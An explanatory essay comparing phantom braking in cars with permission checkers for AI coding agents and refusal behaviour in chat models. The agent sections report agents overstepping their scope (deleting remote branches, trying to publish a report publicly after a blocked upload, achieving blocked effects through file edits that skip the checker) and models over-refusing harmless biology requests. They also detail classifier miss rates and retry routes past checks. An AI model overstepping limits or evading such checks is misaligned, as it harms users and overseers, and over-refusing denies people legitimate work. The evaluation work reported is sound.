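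Counting crashes per vehicle avoids that problem. There was one reported crash for every 10,400 Daimler trucks and one for every 98,000 Hondas. But a long-haul truck covers many times the distance of a private car, which could explain most of that difference. Hondas and Teslas are easier to compare because both are private cars. At Honda's rate, the Teslas would have had about seven crashes, but NHTSA found none. That fits with the Tesla fault causing milder braking.

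### Why harder braking does more harm

Suppose two vehicles are doing 65 mph, one second apart, which is a gap of 29 metres. The vehicle in front slows for nothing. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows in exactly the same way. By the time both have reached the new speed, the gap has shrunk by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time:

| What the vehicle in front does | Speed lost | Gap lost |
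|---|---|---|
| Brakes briefly, as Daimler describes | 5 mph | 3 metres |
| Slows like a typical Tesla in the complaints | 15 mph | 10 metres |
| Stops completely | 65 mph | 44 metres |

Only the complete stop takes more than the 29 metres available. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the second hits the first after about four seconds, at a closing speed of 20 mph. The driver behind may also react more slowly than they would to a real hazard, because drivers don't expect a vehicle to stop on an empty road.

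The heavier the vehicle in front, the worse that collision is likely to be for the people in the car behind. If a 1.8-tonne car runs into another of the same weight at a closing speed of 20 mph and they move on together, each changes speed by 10 mph. If it runs into a loaded 36-tonne truck instead, the car changes speed by 19 mph and the truck by about 1 mph. The car may also slide under the trailer, which puts the people inside at further risk.

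The Tesla case is the most relevant to the argument for responding first, which recommends gentle slowing. The many complaints, with no recorded crash, suggest that a car that slows moderately when it doesn't need to will annoy a lot of people without putting others in much danger.

### What emergency braking prevents

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the best recent estimate of AEB's benefit. PARTS, the partnership between NHTSA and carmakers that published it, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023.

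| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, with any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |

The last row is for vehicles with pedestrian AEB. PARTS suggests the benefit is smaller for the worst rear-end crashes because these often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle.

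The technology has also improved. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, found that it reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in model years 2021 to 2023.

US light vehicles, which number roughly 280 million, were involved in nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. By a rough estimate, 295,125 average vehicles, the number in the Honda investigation, would therefore run into the vehicle ahead about 2,300 times a year without AEB. Halving that prevents more than 1,100 crashes a year. The Honda investigation has three reported crashes from several years of driving. Even if only one false-braking crash in 100 were reported, AEB would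 still prevent many more crashes than it caused.

This evidence strongly supports premise 5 for AEB in cars. It does not cover Daimler's trucks, because PARTS studied only vehicles under 10,000 pounds. It is also weak evidence about unrecognized objects, because nearly all the measured benefit comes from braking for other vehicles, and PARTS did not estimate how often AEB prevents a car from hitting fallen cargo. The benefit for pedestrians was much smaller, so success with one kind of obstacle may not carry over to another.

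### What the figures leave out

PARTS did not know how far each vehicle had travelled, so it used a substitute. It assumed that AEB has no effect on how often a vehicle gets hit from behind, and used those crashes to stand for exposure to traffic. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$1 - \frac{S_e / C_e}{S_u / C_u}$$

where $S$ is the number of vehicles that ran into the one ahead, $C$ is the number hit from behind, and $e$ and $u$ stand for vehicles equipped and unequipped with AEB. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

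Phantom braking would cause the kind of crash in which the equipped vehicle is hit from behind. Suppose false alarms raise such crashes by 5% among equipped vehicles. $C_e$ is then too large, and the true reduction in striking crashes is 46.6%, not 49.1%. The extra crashes also count as harm. If unequipped vehicles have 100 crashes of each kind, AEB would prevent about 47 and cause 5, for a net reduction of about 42.

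False alarms would cancel the whole benefit only if they raised the number of vehicles hit from behind by about a third. An increase that large would probably have shown up in the comparisons based on miles travelled that PARTS cites to support its choice of control group.

PARTS also recorded whether a vehicle left the factory with AEB, not whether the system was on at the time of the crash. The 49.1% reduction is therefore an average over drivers who kept AEB on and those who switched it off. If a tenth of the drivers had switched it off, the reduction for the rest would be about 55%.

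NHTSA's investigations can miss false alarms because the agency learns of one only if someone reports it to the agency or the manufacturer. After a rear-end crash, the driver behind may take the blame without anyone suspecting that a false alarm made the car in front brake. The published summaries also leave out mileage and the number of correct activations, so readers can't use them to calculate what share of activations were false.

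### Why most early alarms would be false

American drivers cover around 3 trillion miles a year, so 2.2 million rear-end crashes work out at one for every 1.4 million miles. Drivers narrowly avoid many others. Suppose a car really needs emergency braking once every 100,000 miles, and that in each mile it passes ten harmless things that could pass for an obstacle, such as shadows, signs and bags. It then meets a million harmless things for each real emergency. If its detector catches 95% of the emergencies, the results depend on how often it mistakes a harmless thing for a danger:

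| Harmless things that set off an alarm | Distance between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 miles | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 miles | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 miles | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 miles | 49% |

A detector that correctly ignored 99.9% of harmless things would still be wrong in more than 99.9% of its alarms. Even if a miss did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, braking at every alarm would be slightly worse than ignoring them all. If the detector mistook only 1 in 100,000 harmless things for hazards, most of its alarms would still be false, but braking would be clearly worthwhile at the same ratio of harms. It would not be worthwhile for a truck with a car close behind, if a needless stop there did a tenth as much harm as a miss.

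Automatic emergency braking (AEB) keeps false alarms rare partly by waiting, because few harmless things still look like an obstacle a second before the car would reach them. Requiring several detections in a row also reduces false alarms, but it adds delay, as Uber's one-second wait did until the company removed it.

To stop from 50 mph, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking 1.2 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. That is twice as early as at 25 mph and from four times the distance, where it is harder to tell whether a shape is in the car's path. This would be even harder for a car that responded three seconds before impact. Many more false alarms would be tolerable only if its first response were mild.

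Premise 5 is therefore well supported for hard braking at the last moment and plausible for gentle slowing earlier. These records do not support braking hard and early for everything a car does not recognize.

### The US standard and its steel plate

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which will require AEB on new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA expects it to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes two tests for false alarms:

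1. A car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that road crews use to cover trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. It is harmless to drive over, but metal reflects radar strongly.
2. A car drives at 80 km/h between two stationary dummy vehicles, with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels. They are close to its path but not in it.

Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its own braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

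Passing the tests shows that, in good conditions, the car does not brake hard for two well-known causes of false alarms. The tests take place in daylight on a dry, even track, and the rules exclude rain, fog, driving towards a low sun and overhead structures. Yet Daimler Truck North America warned customers about a Kentucky overpass with a feature that set off its trucks' emergency brakes. It advised them to avoid the overpass and asked the state to fix the problem. The standard does not cover trucks that heavy, but the company's engineers thought other makers' systems would probably react to the overpass too.

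The 0.25 g limit also allows milder phantom braking. A car that braked just under the limit for two seconds would lose about 11 mph and still pass. Tesla owners complained about slowdowns in this range.

Testers also cannot tell from a few runs that false alarms are rare. To be 95% confident that a car brakes for fewer than 1 in 10,000 steel plates, they would need about 30,000 runs without a false alarm. And because carmakers know about the plate in advance, they can train or program a car to recognize it. Passing is then weak evidence of how the car would respond to an object that was not in the test.

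The tests for real danger have a similar limit. The standard defines AEB as a system that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its braking tests use only a dummy vehicle and pedestrian mannequins, so a car could pass without ever braking for another object, such as a mattress.

In late 2026 the standard was law, but carmakers did not yet have to comply. The current deadline for most of them is September 1, 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that a trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025 and that the case was still on hold in April 2026. On November 24, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal mostly to misses, since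 2025 model-year cars struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the proposed delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Those systems vary widely in ability. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty carmakers have now kept a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. A system can qualify by slowing a car by 10 mph in a single test at 25 mph, though many current systems do much better. The delay would postpone the two false-alarm tests, which the voluntary promise does not include.

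### Whether drivers keep trusting the brakes

Even when a false alarm doesn't cause a crash, it can do harm by leading the driver to switch AEB off. In the group of 295,125 average cars, AEB prevents more than 1,100 crashes a year. If 1 in 100 owners drove without it because of false alarms, about 11 more crashes would happen each year, compared with three in the whole Honda investigation. Lost trust could therefore cause more crashes than phantom braking does directly.

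Neither NHTSA's investigations nor the crash data measure how many drivers respond this way. The nearest evidence is about lane-keeping systems. PARTS cites earlier research showing that drivers use these systems less than other kinds of driver assistance, and expects customers to accept them more readily if they perform better. Drivers evidently leave some safety features off. But lane-keeping can irritate people even when it works correctly, by tugging at the wheel, so its lower use does not show how drivers respond to phantom braking.

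Drivers who leave the system on may learn to override it. Tesla owners typically pressed the accelerator when their cars slowed for no reason, and Daimler told truck drivers who had to use the Kentucky overpass to be ready to override the brakes there. Overriding the system is sensible during a false alarm, but drivers may also do it out of habit when the obstacle is real. NHTSA's summaries of the Tesla and Daimler cases do not describe any crash that happened this way.

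Standard 127 forbids carmakers from giving drivers a control that reduces AEB below the required performance, but they may offer an off switch to the police and let AEB turn off in certain modes, such as towing. John Bozzella, the president of the carmakers' trade group, said the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", as Harris and colleagues report. Bozzella's members would have to pay for better systems, so his forecast is not neutral. But the ban makes a low false-alarm rate more important, because a driver whose car keeps braking for nothing could not turn the system off.

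## Risk checks in software agents and chat assistants

Some programmers turn off the approval requests in coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, much as drivers may switch off their emergency brakes after too many false alarms. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some turned them off altogether. In 2026 the company added "auto mode", in which a classifier makes these decisions for the user.

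An agent can usually stop without doing harm, though stopping halfway through moving a database is an exception. A database stays as it is while a checker decides whether the agent may delete it, unlike a car, which keeps moving while its software decides. Premise 1, that waiting loses time, is therefore weak for most software. The case for responding to danger first depends instead on how hard it is to work out what an agent or its user intends, and on how little harm a needless block does.

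### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests to run a command or change a file but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence is that users started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off.

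*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. A system that inferred its user's wishes from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

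Experienced users still oversee agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that they approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt one. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared server as a test server. Text planted in a file or web page may hijack it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The response is the same in all four cases, so the checker doesn't need to identify the reason.

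In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent prepared to delete branches from the remote server, although the user might have meant only the local copies. Auto mode handles such an action in steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control.
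2. For everything else, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is yes, a second stage looks at the same information again and reasons before it decides. The action goes ahead unless this stage also chooses to block it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands because they might contain planted text.

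Anthropic measured an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. In a session of 100 harmless actions that all reach the classifier, the first stage alone would wrongly block 8.5 on average, and both stages together would wrongly block 0.4. If the errors are independent, about a third of sessions with both stages would have at least one wrongly blocked action.

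The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from only 52 cases. About nine of them were missed, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%.

The value of the second stage depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch about 10 more of the 100 dangerous ones than both stages together, but it would also block about 8,100 more harmless ones. It would be the better choice only if a miss did at least 780 times as much harm as a false block. That is easily true of wiping a production database but not of deleting a scratch file. Frequent false blocks might also lead users to go back to working without checks.

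### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but allowed it on weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also tried a version that received only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. So a checker can detect danger quite well from the action alone, but it also needs some information about what the user wants. A car that hits a child does harm whatever its passenger asked for, but deleting a branch does harm only if the owner wants to keep it, and the command is the same either way.

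Independent tests on vague requests gave much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the limits of the job unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents sometimes achieved the same effect through such edits. The exemption treats all these edits as safe, so it fails when one is dangerous. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

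In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that only the user's own files may be deleted. The three agents' permission checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions.

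Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any earlier command. The checkers could at best have guessed it. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and put the same actions to the checkers again:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
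| Misses, limits stated | 8% | 20 to 26% | 20% |
| False blocks, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False blocks, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Better information reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. It also helped the agents, which attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which sentences written by users probably won't be.

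Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. With a newer model as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On another set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Codex's errors show that a risk score can also make a checker too lenient, because a low estimate of the damage can outweigh the user's limits. Codex rates how risky an action is and, separately, how clearly the user has authorized it. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, even though the user had ruled them out. It nearly always commented that the approved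 action was small or reversible.

Checkers also apply a company's rules more accurately when the rules include examples. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compared checkers that had only definitions of the rules with checkers that also had examples. In one comparison, the examples raised the share of violations caught and lowered false alarms for all twelve models. One model's detection rate rose from 86.4% to 98.5%, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.12% to 0.37%.

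### Comparing the classifier with people

Auto mode misses one dangerous action in six, but the people it replaces may miss more. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that the testers blocked.

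Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers let more than four in five through at the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

The study has other limits. Anthropic designed it and sells the product, although an outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous ones Ji and Yang used. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate, and a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through (Willison (2026), in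 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work.

People did far better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided whether to approve each action themselves blocked 59.6% of those seven.

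Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions. They also faced unwanted actions often enough to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers each faced only one in a whole session. The clearest lesson is that a rare request that describes the consequence in plain words is likely to get more attention than the fiftieth request to approve a line of code.

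A second group in Yan's study had help from a model, which allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the person. Those 10 included all 7 unwanted actions, but people approved the unwanted actions 46% of the time. Asking a tired or indifferent person about a detected danger can therefore be less effective than blocking it.

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

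### Why a false block costs little

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It usually finds one, so most false alarms lead to a single retry. Otherwise, it can ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

OpenAI built a similar checker for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The checker reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer route, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

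The less time a false alarm wastes, the lower the threshold for blocking can be. Suppose a wrongful deletion would waste eight hours of work. If each false block takes five minutes of a person's time, the agent should block under the cost rule when the chance of harm is above about 1%. If the agent loses only ten seconds on a retry, the threshold falls to about 0.03%, or 1 in 2,900. A car can't retry in this way because it can't undo a hard stop in front of a truck.

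Retrying also gives a harmful action another chance to get past the checker. If an agent tried three versions of the same harmful step, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a checker that blocks one version is likely to block a similar one. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, but an agent's next attempt can be worse than its first. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

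### Judging the answer instead of the user

A chat assistant has a similar problem when it can't tell why someone is asking. A question about igniting fireworks from a distance might come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. Developers call such requests dual-use. Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Its model o3 fully answered one wording of the fireworks question and refused another that asked for the same information.

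Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that mostly avoids the question of intent. It scores each answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and rewards the model with

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that follows the safety policy gets $s = 1$, one that seriously violates it gets 0, and a minor violation falls in between. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. With some invented scores for the fireworks question:

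| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial instructions with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safety standards and where to get training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the scores matters because averaging them would give the full instructions a reward of 0.5, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 0.55. The best answer here is partial. It is tolerable for the technician and of little use to the bomber, so the model can give it without knowing which of them is asking. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the technical details and suggested official standards and certified equipment.

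Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer. On other prompts, answers were about as safe as with the old method, except that they were slightly less safe for malicious requests about illegal acts. Answers also became more helpful, and those to malicious prompts gained more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

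They also asked people to judge pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the old one. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

The released models differed more. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to its training method.

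### When a general answer is still unsafe

The method depends on the model being able to give a useful answer that is also safe. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this with 115 sets of requests. Each set contains a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, along with four rewordings of the dual-use version. The researchers gave them to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, and sorted the answers to the dual-use requests by type:

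| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the request | 22% | 52% |
| General answer on the same topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |

Leaving out detailed steps did not reliably make an answer safe, because a general explanation can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Turning the request into a safer task worked much better. The table doesn't prove that the type of answer caused the difference, though, because models may give general answers mainly to the riskiest requests.

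In 53% of the sets of reworded dual-use requests, the models answered every version safely, and in 21% they answered every version unsafely. In the other 25%, safety depended on the wording, the weakness that safe-completions were meant to fix.

Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the requests it had answered unsafely. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognized the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so a system can evidently recognize a danger and still fail to act on it.

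These results come from artificial, single-message requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 20 models tested, graded the answers. On a sample of dual-use answers, its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single person's differed by 0.56. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between general answers and safer tasks.

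### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

A chat assistant raises a false alarm when it refuses a harmless request. Such refusals have become rare on the older tests, which use harmless questions containing alarming words. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on several of these tests in August 2026 and found little room for improvement on the classic ones.

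*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design, in matched groups that differed only in the target. For example, one group contains requests for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates on the same requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Not all of these refusals were wrong, since some of the targets were dangerous.

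Models that refused more requests were not necessarily better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

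*BioFirewall* (2026) reports similar trouble with a defensive task, screening biological sequences for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 also refused 57 of the 100 stand-ins for toxins, and Opus 4.8 refused 71. These refusals also failed the task, because the models were supposed to flag the stand-ins.

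After a refusal in a chat, the user may only need to reword the request or switch to another model. A refusal is more disruptive when the model is running a series of laboratory programs because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, it can end the whole process. A researcher whose topic triggers the refusal may have no alternative, unlike a coding agent that can try another route when blocked.

### Where intent still has to be judged

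OpenAI kept a limited role for intent in its policy. If a user states a wish to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. Such a statement is easy to recognize, and the model can act on it without guessing the intent of users who say nothing.

Guessing is harder to avoid when a legitimate user needs the dangerous details. If a licensed fireworks technician and a bomb-maker send the same question, both get the same partial answer, which is safe but leaves the technician to look elsewhere. A rule based only on the answer's content cannot give the details to the technician and withhold them from the bomb-maker, so the assistant would need some evidence about who is asking.

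For a coding agent, the missing information is usually what the user has allowed, and the user can supply it. Yang and colleagues found that one accurate sentence prevented most errors. But people may be reluctant to decide in advance what to allow. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved two-thirds of them.
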